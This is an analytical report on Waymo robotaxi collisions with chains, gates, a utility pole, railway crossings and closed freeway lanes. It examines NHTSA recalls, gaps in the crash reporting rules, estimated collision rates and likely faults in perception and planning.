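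The filing lists the cause only as "NR", for "not reported", so outsiders can't use it to predict what else the cars might hit. If a filter had deleted thin clusters of lidar points, the same fault would affect the detection of ropes and cables. If the planner had given too much weight to the mapped lane, the cars could also hit much larger objects, such as a dumpster left across an entrance.

Waymo did not dispute NHTSA's complaint that its cars had hit clearly visible objects. It said in the recall report that it had already identified chains, gates and similar barriers as "an area for improvement" through its internal safety processes, and that it was working on software updates when the investigation began.

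Both statements can be true. If Waymo's is accurate, the company found the problem itself, which counts in favour of its internal monitoring. But Waymo does not say when it identified the problem. The earliest of the 16 collisions happened 23 months before the November release, and the cars stayed in driverless service while engineers worked on the repair. Keeping them in service is easier to defend because none of the collisions injured anyone. The recall report does not mention any temporary restriction, such as keeping cars away from entrances with chains, although NHTSA had asked about operating restrictions in June 2024.

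NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 July 2025 without further action. The agency cited its analysis of the available data and two recalls, this one and an earlier one over a collision with a utility pole, according to *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (Shepardson, 2025, Reuters). Waymo said it was pleased with the outcome. NHTSA had counted 367 reports by then, including 109 that involved crashes and one that involved an injury, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators* (CarComplaints). Those totals cover every kind of behaviour investigated.

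NHTSA's decision to close the investigation shows that it was satisfied with Waymo's response. The decision is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because neither account of the closure gives a collision rate for the old or new software.

### Collisions after the repair

Waymo cars hit chains at least four times in the nine months after the whole fleet received the new software. One was the Tempe collision of April 2025, which Platform Aeronaut recorded. Another happened in Phoenix that month, when a car turned left into a parking lot and hit a chain across the entrance (Platform Aeronaut, *Report 30270-11297*, 2025).

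In June 2025, a car in Los Angeles turned into a parking lot and hit a chain that closed off part of it, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11239* (2025). Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11805* (2025) describes a similar collision in Austin in September, when a car hit a chain while crossing connected lots towards an exit. The report lists the University of Texas Police Department as the investigating agency.

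| SGO report | Place and month | Local time | Speed | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30270-10631 | Tempe, April 2025 | 10:13 | 2 mph | Car and pole |
| 30270-11297 | Phoenix, April 2025 | 07:21 | 5 mph | Chain |
| 30270-11239 | Los Angeles, June 2025 | 00:18 | 7 mph | Car and chain |
| 30270-11805 | Austin, September 2025 | 10:37 | 8 mph | Chain |

All four cars were driverless, with the automated system engaged, and were moving slowly in clear or cloudy weather. A car travelling at 8 mph needs about 3.4 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s² after a half-second delay. So each car should have had room to stop unless it recognised the chain only in the last few metres or was not going to brake for it at all.

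The collision times only partly support the idea that the cars relied on a map that did not show a chain hung at night. The Los Angeles collision happened just after midnight, and the Phoenix collision happened at 7:21 a.m., when the owner may not yet have opened the lot. But the collisions in Tempe and Austin happened in the middle of the morning, so poor light cannot explain them. The map could still have been wrong in both places, since an owner may close a lot for a weekend or permanently. In Austin, the chain hung between two lots rather than at an entrance. If a map shows two such lots as connected, the car may plan a route through the chain.

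These collisions show that the new software did not eliminate the problem. Waymo had claimed only that the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The crash reports list the software as version 9 for the Phoenix car and version 10 for the Los Angeles and Austin cars. The recall identifies the repair by its release date, so the version numbers do not show what changed between these collisions.

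The two collisions with raised gate tracks in Chandler, in May and June 2025, also happened after the repair. It is unclear whether Waymo meant the repair to prevent them. The recall covers chains, gates and "other gate-like roadway barriers", but a track stays on the ground when the gate is open, and cars are supposed to drive over it. Judging whether a low metal strip will clear the underside of the car is a different task from braking for a chain, so collisions with tracks should be counted separately.

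### What the reporting rules leave out

NHTSA changed its reporting rules on 16 June 2025, in the middle of this period, which complicates any comparison over time. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced the *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) and introduced a $1,000 property damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles.

The order still requires companies to report most chain collisions, although a chain costs far less than the $1,000 threshold. A company must report a crash with less damage if its vehicle was the only one involved or if its vehicle struck another vehicle or an object. A Waymo car that damages a chain meets both conditions. The Austin collision came after the change, and Waymo reported it although only the chain was damaged. The threshold mostly removes minor crashes in which another vehicle hits the self-driving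 car.

Contacts that cause no damage are more likely to be missing from the public record. The current order defines a crash as an impact that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death, so a company does not have to report a car that pushes against a slack chain, backs away and leaves no mark. According to Platform Aeronaut's copy of the Phoenix report, the collision happened in April, but Waymo learned of the damage to the chain only on 26 June and filed the report in July. The report does not show whether Waymo already knew in April that its car had touched the chain. If nobody had noticed the damage, the collision might never have been reported.

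Sources disagree on whether the older rules covered harmless contacts. The law firm Buchalter's summary, *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), gives the earlier threshold as any injury or property damage. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, describe the original rule as covering any physical contact. Their study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety examined reports up to the end of 2024 and found many trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot.

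If Waymo used to report harmless touches and has since stopped, its collision count would fall even if the software had not improved. This would make the repair look more effective than it was, though by an unknown amount.

The reports are also a poor source for causes. Under NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must update certain reports when they receive new information but need not investigate further to obtain it. A report can therefore meet the rules if it describes the chain, the turn and the damage but not what caused the collision. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep the narrative confidential.

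### How large a share of crashes involve chains and gates

Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, presented a tally for NHTSA of 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The tally covers all companies, and in every crash the automated system had been engaged within the 30 seconds before impact. Of the 1,437 crashes involving light vehicles, 144 (10%) were forward impacts with no other driver involved. The vehicle hit a stationary or other object in 77% of these, a pedestrian or an animal in 15%, and a parked vehicle in 8%.

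In 106 of the 144 forward impacts, the vehicle had no safety driver. In Espeland's chart, chains, cables and ropes account for 12% of these 106 impacts (about 13), and automatic gate arms for 10% (about 11). Debris on the road accounts for 17%, and speed bumps and other blows to the underside for 13%. This last group probably includes the impacts with gate tracks in Chandler.

Chains and gate arms account for nearly a quarter of driverless forward impacts but less than 2% of all the light-vehicle crashes in the tally. Most of the other crashes involved another vehicle, which often ran into the back or side of the self-driving car. Forward impacts with fixed objects are a better guide to a car's own failures, because no other driver contributed to them.

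These shares do not measure how likely a car is to hit a chain. If the software became better at avoiding debris but hit chains as often as before, chains would account for a larger share of crashes. Espeland calls the figures descriptive statistics and draws no conclusions about safety from them.

### Collision rates before and after the repair

Testing Waymo's claim of a significant reduction requires knowing how many miles its cars drove, because the fleet was growing quickly. NHTSA does not require companies to publish their mileage, so the estimate below combines figures from several sources.

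According to Waymo figures cited by Teoh and colleagues, the company's cars drove 20.9 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 13.5 million in San Francisco and 5.03 million in Los Angeles in 2024, or about 39.4 million in total. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened a later investigation, puts the total since operations began at 100 million miles as of July 2025, with about two million more each week by October.

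Waymo's total mileage at the end of 2024 is missing. It must have been more than 39.4 million miles, and the estimate assumes 50 million. On that assumption, Waymo would have driven another 50 million miles between January and mid-July 2025 and about 20 million more by the end of September, for a total of about 70 million in the nine months after the repair. If weekly mileage grew linearly from its 2024 average to two million in October 2025, the split would be closer to 60 million miles before the repair and 60 million after.

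The comparison also needs to count the same kind of collision before and after the repair. Waymo's total of 16 mixes chains with gates, so NHTSA's tally is a better starting point. It includes about 13 driverless collisions with chains, cables or ropes up to June 2025. If three of these are the collisions in Tempe, Phoenix and Los Angeles, ten happened earlier. Some of the ten may have involved other companies' cars, so ten is a high estimate for Waymo. The four chain collisions after the repair are a minimum, because a full search of NHTSA's files might turn up more.

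With counts this small, chance can change the rate a lot. A Poisson interval, which suits rare and independent events, gives the range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the count. For k collisions in m million miles, the 95% interval runs from χ²(0.025; 2k)/2m to χ²(0.975; 2k+2)/2m, where χ²(p; n) is the value below which a chi-squared variable with n degrees of freedom falls with probability p.

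| Collisions counted | Period | Number | Million miles | Rate per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains, cables and ropes | July 2021 to December 2024 | about 10 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.37 |
| Chains | January to September 2025 | at least 4 | 70 | 0.06 | 0.02 to 0.15 |
| Chains, gates and similar barriers | 2024 | 10 to 15 | 39.4 | 0.25 to 0.38 | 0.12 to 0.63 |
| Chains and gate tracks | January to September 2025 | at least 6 | 70 | 0.09 | 0.03 to 0.19 |

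On these figures, cars hit chains about 3.5 times as often per mile before the repair as after it. If the repair had made no difference, there would be only about a 2% chance of at least ten of the 14 chain collisions falling in the earlier period. That supports Waymo's claim, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. If mileage was equal in the two periods, the chance rises to 9%. If instead two of the ten earlier collisions happened in the first months of 2025, the split becomes eight to six, and the chance of at least eight falling in the earlier period is about 18%.

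The broader category in the table's third row comes from Waymo's recall report. At least ten of the 16 collisions happened in 2024 (the nine that Waymo added and the one on 25 April), and at most 15 did, because the first was in December 2022. At the 2024 rate, Waymo's cars would have had between 18 and 27 such collisions in the 70 million miles after the repair.

The six collisions in the last row are well below that, but the two rows cover different types of collision. The last row excludes gate arms and swing gates, which Waymo's category includes, and it includes gate tracks, which that category may not cover. The total would reach the old rate only if there had also been at least 12 collisions with gates after the repair.

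Miles are also an imperfect measure of how often the cars encounter chains. They encounter them mostly in parking lots and at private entrances, so collisions per mile would fall if Waymo picked up more passengers at the kerb or stopped serving certain lots, and would rise if it expanded into areas with more gated properties. A better measure would be collisions per thousand chained or gated entrances encountered, but Waymo does not publish how often its cars encounter one.

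There is no ready benchmark for human drivers either. Teoh and colleagues found that driverless Waymo cars had crashes serious enough to report to the police 68% less often than human drivers in the same areas. But they excluded incidents in parking lots and driveways, because police records usually omit them, and they did not count being hit by a parking gate arm as a crash. Their result is therefore of little use for judging collisions with chains. A human driver who hits a chain at 5 mph has little reason to call the police, and no database records how often it happens.

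## Gate arms and swing gates that move

To avoid a chain, a car has to detect it and stop. A gate can open and close, so the car also has to judge whether an open gate will still be open a few seconds later. In several of Waymo's collisions with gates, the car had already stopped for the closed gate, so it had very probably detected the gate.

### Following another vehicle through

Four collisions between April 2024 and June 2026 happened in almost the same way. In one, a Waymo car stopped outside the gate arm of a parking lot in Paradise Valley, Arizona. An SUV approached from the other side and the arm rose. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-9192* (2024), the Waymo car yielded to the SUV, drove in at 5 mph and hit the arm as it swung down.

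In the Los Angeles collision of December 2024, the other vehicle had gone through when the arm came down on the front of the car, which was moving at 4 mph. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-10561* (2025) describes a Waymo car waiting behind a passenger car at a closed arm in Atlanta in April 2025. The arm rose for the passenger car, the Waymo car followed at 5 mph, and the arm came down on its front. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-15671* (2026) records the same sequence behind an SUV in Scottsdale in June 2026, with a pair of arms and at 2 mph.

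Parking gates commonly let in one vehicle at a time. A ticket, card or sensor raises the arm, and the arm comes down once another sensor detects that the vehicle has passed. In all four cases the arm had risen for another vehicle, so the most likely error is that the software treated the entrance as open to its own car too.

Driving slowly makes this mistake more likely to end in a collision. Suppose a car waits 3 m from the arm, then accelerates at 1 m/s² to 5 mph. Its front reaches the arm after about 2.5 seconds. If the arm starts to fall as the car sets off and takes two seconds to come down, it is already down when the car arrives.

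The car could still stop if it reacted to the falling arm. The table covers the three collisions between a gate arm and the front of a car. It compares how far the car travels during a two-second fall with how far it needs to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s².

| Collision | Speed | Distance covered in 2 seconds | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scottsdale, June 2026 | 2 mph | 1.8 m | 0.5 m |
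| Los Angeles, December 2024 | 4 mph | 3.6 m | 1.3 m |
| Atlanta, April 2025 | 5 mph | 4.5 m | 1.7 m |

On these assumptions, each car had room to stop after the arm began to move. According to the Scottsdale report, the car "continued to proceed" as the arms began to lower. So the car probably set off when it should have waited, and then either detected the movement late or responded to it late. The reports do not show whether the detection or the response was late.

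Two other collisions in Los Angeles need a different explanation, because neither report mentions another vehicle. In June 2025, a gate arm opened for a Waymo car leaving a parking lot, then closed while the car was moving slowly through the exit. The car then drove into the closed arm at 1 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11295* (2025). The software may have kept treating the arm as open after it closed.

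A month later, at 4:11 a.m., a car stopped for a closed arm and then drove into it at 2 mph while it was still closed (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-11467* (2025)). The perception system may have stopped detecting the arm at close range, or the planner may have stopped treating it as an obstacle after a wait. The problem was not a failure to predict how the arm would move.

The Atlanta collision and these two happened in the nine months after the repair covered by recall 25E-034. They bring the known collisions with chains, gate tracks and gates in that period to nine, still well below the 18 to 27 expected at the 2024 rate. The Scottsdale collision shows that the problem with following another vehicle persisted for at least 18 months after the repair.

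### What the software has to keep track of

Waymo has not published how its software models gates, but the way gates work implies some minimum requirements. The software needs the position of the hinge and the length of the arm, because together they determine the swept area, the space the arm can move through. It needs the arm's current angle and how fast that angle is changing. It also has to distinguish four states (closed, opening, open and closing) and estimate when the state will next change.

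The angle matters because a partly raised arm can still be too low for a car to pass under. If a 3 m arm is hinged 1 m above the ground and raised to an angle θ above the horizontal, its height at a horizontal distance of x metres from the hinge is 1 + x tan θ metres. In the middle of a 3 m lane, the arm clears a roof lidar 1.9 m high only when θ is more than about 31°.

A tracker that labels a gate arm static predicts that it will stay where it is. That prediction is right for a closed arm until it opens, but wrong for a raised arm that is about to come down. A tracker built for vehicles may do little better, because it usually represents each object as a box moving along a path, whereas an arm rotates about one end.

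The change of shape can also interrupt tracking. A closed arm is a thin bar across the lane, and a raised one is a thin pole beside it. If the software treats them as two different objects, it loses the record that the pole was blocking the lane a few seconds earlier. Uber's software similarly lost tracking history when it reclassified the woman with the bicycle.

A raised arm is also hard to see from nearby. If a lidar is 1.9 m above the ground and its highest laser points 15° upwards, it can detect nothing above about 2.7 m at a distance of 3 m. It would miss the tip of the example arm, which is 4 m high when the arm is vertical. In the first 10° of the arm's fall, the tip moves 52 cm sideways, but the highest part within the lidar's view moves only 30 cm. A forward camera also misses the top of the arm if its view does not extend far enough upwards.

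Even if the software measured the arm's angle perfectly, it could not tell from the angle alone which vehicle the arm had opened for. It could infer this from other events, such as a car stopping at a card reader just before the arm rises, or the arm falling after each car in a queue. A simple rule would be to assume that an arm that rose for another vehicle is about to close.

Such a rule would sometimes be wrong. Operators leave some gates up for a whole evening, and a car that waited for its own turn there would block the entrance needlessly. At other gates the car would wait forever, because without a driver it cannot take a ticket. The Paradise Valley report mentions no way for the car to raise the arm itself, although its pickup point lay beyond the gate. Meeting the passenger outside might have been a better solution there.

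### Gates that close on a car or open into it

Some gates hit the car's side or rear. In November 2023, a closing gate at an apartment complex in Tempe struck a Waymo car's rear side sensors (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-6854* (2023)). In January 2024, another car tried to enter an apartment complex in Scottsdale while the gate was closing, and the gate caught its rear corner, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7058* (2024). A truck towed that car, and NHTSA's *PE24016 Open Resume* (2024) lists the crash among those that prompted the agency's investigation. In the Scottsdale collision of August 2024, the gate struck both passenger-side doors. All three cars were travelling at 10 mph.

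The front of each car had passed the gate, which suggests a timing error. A car 4.7 m long takes just over a second to pass a fixed point at 10 mph, and in that time the edge of a gate closing at 0.4 m/s moves about 40 cm. A planner that checked only whether the front would fit could choose a path on which the gate hits the rear. It has to check the whole length of the car against the gate's predicted position at each moment.

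A gate that opens towards the car creates the opposite problem, because the opening gate is the hazard. In Tempe in October 2025, a Waymo car was waiting at the kerb for a passenger near a gated entrance when another car approached from the other side and the gate swung out into the road towards the Waymo car. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-12044* (2025) adds that the Waymo car then drove forward, and the gate struck its right rear side. The Waymo car may have been trying to avoid the gate, or it may have been leaving without accounting for it.

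The next month in Atlanta, a car stopped for a closed gate in the rain and then moved forward at 1 mph. The gate opened into the front of the car, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13090* (2025).

A car can stop short of a closed gate and still be in its path when it opens. The tip of a gate of length L reaches a car at distance d from the closed position when sin θ = d/L, where θ is the angle the gate has turned. Suppose a 3 m gate opens through 90° in 12 seconds at a steady speed. Its tip reaches a car 2 m away after about 5.6 seconds, and a car 1 m away after about 2.6 seconds. To be safe, the car has to wait at least 3 m back and determine which way the gate opens.

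### Human drivers and parking gates

Gate arms also hit human drivers' cars. Parking operators put up signs reading "one car at a time" because people try to follow the car ahead. No published figure shows how often the arm hits them, so Waymo's reports cannot show whether its cars do better or worse than people.

The available records would make human drivers look better than they are. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, notes that around half of all crashes go unreported, whereas companies with driverless cars have to report most of theirs. Gate arms account for about a tenth of driverless cars' forward impacts, but without a comparable count for human drivers, that share can't show which of the two is better at avoiding them.

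### Railway crossings

A railway crossing arm looks like a parking arm, but it closes the road to everybody until the train has passed, and flashing red lights can still require a car to wait when the arm is up. Mistakes are also far more dangerous at a crossing, because a car that wrongly goes may be on the tracks when a train arrives, while waiting unnecessarily only loses a little time. The software should therefore require much stronger evidence that the way is open than it would at a parking lot.

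In Mountain View, California, in February 2026, a Waymo car correctly stayed stopped after the gate arms had lifted, because the lights were still flashing. A human driver behind it drove forward and hit it from behind, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13977* (2026).

In Austin on 7 March 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped between the crossing arm and the tracks as a train approached. BGR's *Waymo Driverless Taxi Narrowly Avoids Disaster At Railroad Crossing* reports the company's explanation that the lights had just started flashing and that stopping before the arm would have meant braking so hard that a car behind might have hit it. By that account, the car detected the signal, and the problem was how it responded.

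Waymo said the car had stopped more than 2.5 m from the tracks. That may have been enough to avoid the train, but Texas tells drivers to stop at least 15 feet (4.6 m) from the nearest rail, according to Land Line's *Waymo driverless vehicle has close call with train*. Waymo stopped using routes with similar crossings while it did more testing. It also cited more than 300 similar crossings without trouble, but one bad stop in about 300 would be a high rate for an error that can put a car in front of a train.

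A case in San Diego shows why a car cannot treat every closed gate as impassable. In November 2026, a Waymo car backed through the crossing gates at a trolley station, according to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026). Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, citing the local broadcaster CBS8, reports that the car had stopped on the tracks as the gates came down around it, and that a station guard said two passengers got out before it reversed.

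A car trapped on the tracks is much safer breaking a gate than staying put, so reversing may have been the right decision. Stopping on the tracks was the more serious error. The transit agency is investigating, and Waymo did not answer KPBS's questions about the cause.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving at crossings

Most reported failures at railway crossings involve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 driver assistance system, so the driver remains responsible for stopping. There is little official evidence on crossings. NHTSA's *PE25012 Open Resume* (2025), which opened an investigation of FSD in October 2025, counts 58 incidents, mostly involving red traffic lights or wrong lanes. It mentions railway crossings only as a place where similar behaviour might occur.

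Two months later, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) explicitly included crossings in the alleged defect. NHTSA asks Tesla to identify which incidents happened at crossings and to explain how FSD perceives crossings. For crashes, it also asks for records like those it had requested from Waymo, plus data on the driver's pedal use. Neither document gives a count of failures at crossings or concludes that FSD caused one.

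Most of the detail comes from owners' accounts and videos. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports that in September 2025, six drivers told NBC News about problems at rail crossings, and four of them provided videos. NBC found seven more videos online. A letter from two senators, published by Senator Markey's office (2025), describes an Ohio driver's video in which the car hit a crossing arm even though the lights had been flashing for several seconds.

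Jalopnik's *Stopping Safely At A Railroad Crossing Still Too Much* describes another owner's video, from March 2026, of a Tesla driving through descending arms at 23 mph in West Covina, California. The problem may have persisted through several software updates. In the Electrek article *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) reported that a car running version 14.3.7 nearly drove into a train in August, according to the driver. He wrote that NBC had counted more than 40 accounts by then.

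These videos are good evidence that the cars failed to stop, and so many similar accounts are hard to dismiss. But a video of the road does not show whether FSD was engaged or whether the driver was pressing the accelerator. The accounts also do not provide a failure rate, because nobody has published how many crossings FSD handled without trouble.

Lambert also writes that NHTSA's investigation had expanded to about 2.9 million cars and was one step short of a recall demand. But the document that opened the investigation had already estimated 2.88 million. NHTSA's *PE24031 Close Resume* records that a separate investigation, of FSD in poor visibility, was upgraded to an engineering analysis, the stage before a possible recall demand. Lambert may have confused the two investigations.

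## A utility pole and closed freeway ramps: obstacles whose importance was misjudged

A self-driving car can detect and track an obstacle and still drive into it if its software underestimates the harm a collision would do. In June 2024, Waymo described such an error in unusual detail after one of its cars hit a utility pole.

### A pole in an alley

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car was driving down an alley in Phoenix to pick up a passenger when it pulled over and hit a wooden pole. *Waymo issues another recall after driverless taxi crash* (SiliconANGLE, 2024) reports that it was moving at 8 mph. The poles in the alley stood at street level inside yellow lines, according to *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis to Give Telephone Poles a Higher 'Damage Score'* (DeMattia, 2024). The crash damaged the car but injured nobody.

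Waymo recalled the software and maps of 672 cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions, all of which had to hold for such a collision to happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no "hard road edge" between it and the driveable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover.
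- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

Press accounts blamed the low damage score and the missing road edge, and the filing confirms both. Some accounts described the repair more specifically than the filing did. DeMattia wrote that Waymo had given telephone poles a higher score, and The Robot Report, a trade publication, attributed a similar explanation to the company. In the filing, Waymo wrote only that the new software improved the response to poles and similar permanent objects. Raising the score is the obvious way to do that, but Waymo could also have made the planner avoid poles regardless of their score.

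Like the later report on chains and gates that NHTSA published, the filing gives no cause. But its description of the defect is far more informative, because it mentions a score that the software calculates. A perception system can score only an object it has detected, so a lack of signal did not cause this crash.

### How a planner weighs the harm of a collision

Sensors detect many things that a car can safely drive through. Lidar picks up steam above a manhole, and cameras record leaves and plastic bags blowing across the road. Braking for any of these would be reacting to a false positive, so developers need to estimate how much harm hitting each object would do.

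Waymo has not published how it calculates or uses its damage score. In a common design, the planner gives each possible path a cost and chooses the cheapest:

cost = p × D + C

Here p is the probability that the path leads to contact with the object, D is the harm from that contact, and C covers the path's other drawbacks, such as hard braking, delay or breaking a traffic rule. The table uses invented numbers and treats a collision as certain if the car keeps going.

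| Object | D | Cost of driving on | Cost of avoiding it | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plastic bag on a freeway | 1 | 1 | 20 | Drive on |
| Pole with a correct score | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3 | Avoid |
| Pole with the bag's score | 1 | 1 | 3 | Drive on |

In the last row, the planner calculates correctly and still drives into the pole, because it assigns a higher penalty to stopping somewhere less convenient than to the harm it expects from the collision. Better sensors would not help, because the planner's estimate of p, the probability of contact, is already 1.

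The real score also seems to have been badly wrong, because a car moving at 8 mph can easily avoid a pole, and even a moderate score should have been enough to make it do so. The software may have misclassified the pole as something soft, such as a bush, and scored it low for that reason. Or it may have recognised the pole and still scored it too low. It is unclear from the filing which of these happened.

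If the score depends on what the object is, the way the software handles uncertainty matters a lot. Suppose it assigns a 99.5% probability to the object being harmless (D = 1) and a 0.5% probability to it being a pole (D = 1,000). If it uses only the most likely answer, it sets D at 1 and drives on. If it uses the probability-weighted average, it sets D at about 6 and avoids the object in the alley, where the penalty for avoiding it is 3.

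On the freeway, averaging can make the car brake hard for a harmless bag. With a penalty of 20 for hard braking, the car would still drive through a bag that had a 0.5% chance of being a solid object. At a 2% chance, D reaches about 21 and the car brakes. The software would therefore have to be more than 98% sure that a bag was a bag to avoid braking.

### Why a wrong score could stay hidden

The recall covers software and maps going back to March 2022, more than two years before the crash. Waymo's cars must have passed many utility poles in that time.

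The four conditions probably explain this. Most poles in a city stand behind a kerb. If the map records the kerb as a hard edge, the planner excludes any path that reaches the pole, so the damage score makes no difference. Where the map lacks that edge, a rubbish bin or parked car beside the pole may keep the self-driving car away. A wrong score would cause a crash only where both protections were absent and the car had a reason to pull over.

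So good driving is weak evidence that every part of the software works. To test the score by itself, engineers would have to remove the road edge from the map in a simulation and check whether the car still avoided the pole.

Waymo began correcting the map on the day of the crash, and by 6 June every affected car had the corrected map and software. The map repair is more dependable at a known pole, because a car that must not cross a mapped edge does not need to assess what stands behind it. But it protects only against permanent objects that Waymo's mappers have recorded, while the software repair should also work at a pole they missed. Waymo published no test results for either repair.

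### Thirteen entries into closed freeway work zones

Waymo's cars began using Phoenix freeways in November 2025, according to KJZZ's *After a 2-month pause for updates, Waymos gradually return to Phoenix freeways* (2026). Within six months they had driven into closed work zones 13 times, and Waymo recalled the software of 3,871 cars.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes two groups of events. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned work zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars entered closed lanes on 18 May by driving between the cones that separated those lanes from the open one.

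All 13 entries happened on three days. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, whereas one human driver's lapse is little evidence of what the next driver will do. The 13 entries are therefore weaker evidence of how often the software fails than 13 unrelated errors would be. They are also a reason for the company to warn the whole fleet as soon as the first car makes the mistake.

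Waymo attributed the defect to the software failing to recognise the work zone "and/or" wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing does not link either explanation to particular cars in the Bay Area, but it reports that the cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" the closure signs.

A passenger's account fits either explanation. Elliot Slade, who rode through a San Francisco work zone in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Software that did not register the closure might well accelerate, since a closed lane is usually empty.

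### A barrier made mostly of gaps

A row of cones physically blocks very little space. Cones 36 cm wide, placed 40 m apart along a lane line, obstruct less than 1% of it.

A car can change lanes through such a gap without touching anything. If a car of width w moves forwards at speed v and sideways at speed u, it needs a gap about wv/u long to cross the line. A car 2 m wide that moves sideways at 1.2 m/s needs about 34 m at 45 mph, so it fits between two cones 40 m apart. At 65 mph it would have to steer only a little more sharply to fit through the same gap.

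The software can detect every cone, measure its position to the centimetre and correctly conclude that the path between two of them is clear. To stay off the closed ramp, it has to treat the cones as one object. It could look for cones spaced regularly along a smooth line, join them up, and treat that line as a road edge.

Each of those steps can fail. If a truck knocks over a cone, the software could mistake the resulting 80 m gap for the end of the row. Cones left along the shoulder also form a line, without closing anything. And a straight row does not show which side is closed. Drivers learn that from the signs and from the start of the row, where the cones slant across the lane to direct traffic out of it. A car that joins the freeway further along does not pass the start of the row.

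Damage scores do not help with cones, because a cone is light and soft and its correct score is low. The same is true of the plastic tape that police stretch across a street. The danger is behind these barriers, where people may be working on foot and the road surface may be missing. The planner therefore has to penalize any path that crosses the closure itself, as part of C.

Waymo's other explanation, about priorities, concerns the size of the penalty for crossing the cones. For example, if a truck has stopped ahead in the open lane, and the penalty is 80 for braking behind it but 50 for crossing the cones, the planner will cross the cones even though it has recognised the closure. A larger penalty would prevent this, but developers cannot make it unlimited, because crossing a row of cones is sometimes the only way to avoid a serious crash. A car that does so should then slow down and find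 a way out, but according to the filing, Waymo's cars could continue "at speed".

### Which repair addresses which error

These cases differ from a missed chain in which term of the cost formula was wrong. If perception fails to report a chain, the planner sets p near zero, so the product of p and D is small even when D is high. With the pole, p was high but D was too low. With the cones, p and D may both have been right, but the software left the closure out of C or gave it too little weight.

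| Repair | Error it addresses | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard road edge on the map | The planned path reaches a known permanent object | Anything that somebody places there after the mapping |
| Higher damage score | The software treats a solid object as harmless | Objects it does not detect, and closures marked with soft objects |
| Better recognition of closures | The software detects cones or signs but does not treat the lane as closed | Solid objects that mark no closure, such as poles |
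| Higher priority for closures | Another hazard outweighs a closure that the software has recognised | Closures it has not recognised |
| Operating restriction | Any error on the restricted roads | The same error on other roads |

Waymo's repair for recall 26E035 changed both its software and its operations. The new software recognises freeway work zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also now identifies planned closures in advance and can give a car more remote help if it enters one.

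Advance notice suits the Phoenix cases best. If road authorities tell Waymo about planned closures, it can route its cars around them without relying on the cars to read a sign at freeway speed. Advance notice helps less when crews set up a closure on short notice or move it during the night.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June 2026 and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. It started to resume freeway driving on 25 June, and passengers returned to the freeways in late July, first in Phoenix. Gizmodo's *Waymo Returns to Freeways After Recall* quotes the company's statement that service would cover its whole area, "including areas with construction".

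### More closed lanes in the autumn

The repair did not solve the problem. Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes in eight more incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and in three more on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company reported no collisions or injuries.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo changed its software again on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed, the same situation as in May.

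It is harder to tell whether the June repair helped at all. Waymo counted 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet had grown by about 16% between the two recalls, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring period. The cars may have failed less often per closure in the autumn, but Waymo does not publish how many freeway miles they drove or how many closures they passed, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate.

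In another incident on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic, without cones, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. This manoeuvre is known as a traffic break. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, according to Rivers. The shoulder was physically open, like the space between two cones. The car had probably detected the patrol cars, since it was trying to get round them, but it treated them as slow traffic rather than as an order to stay back.

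California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV cited this incident and one on 5 November, when three Waymo cars drove into a work zone.

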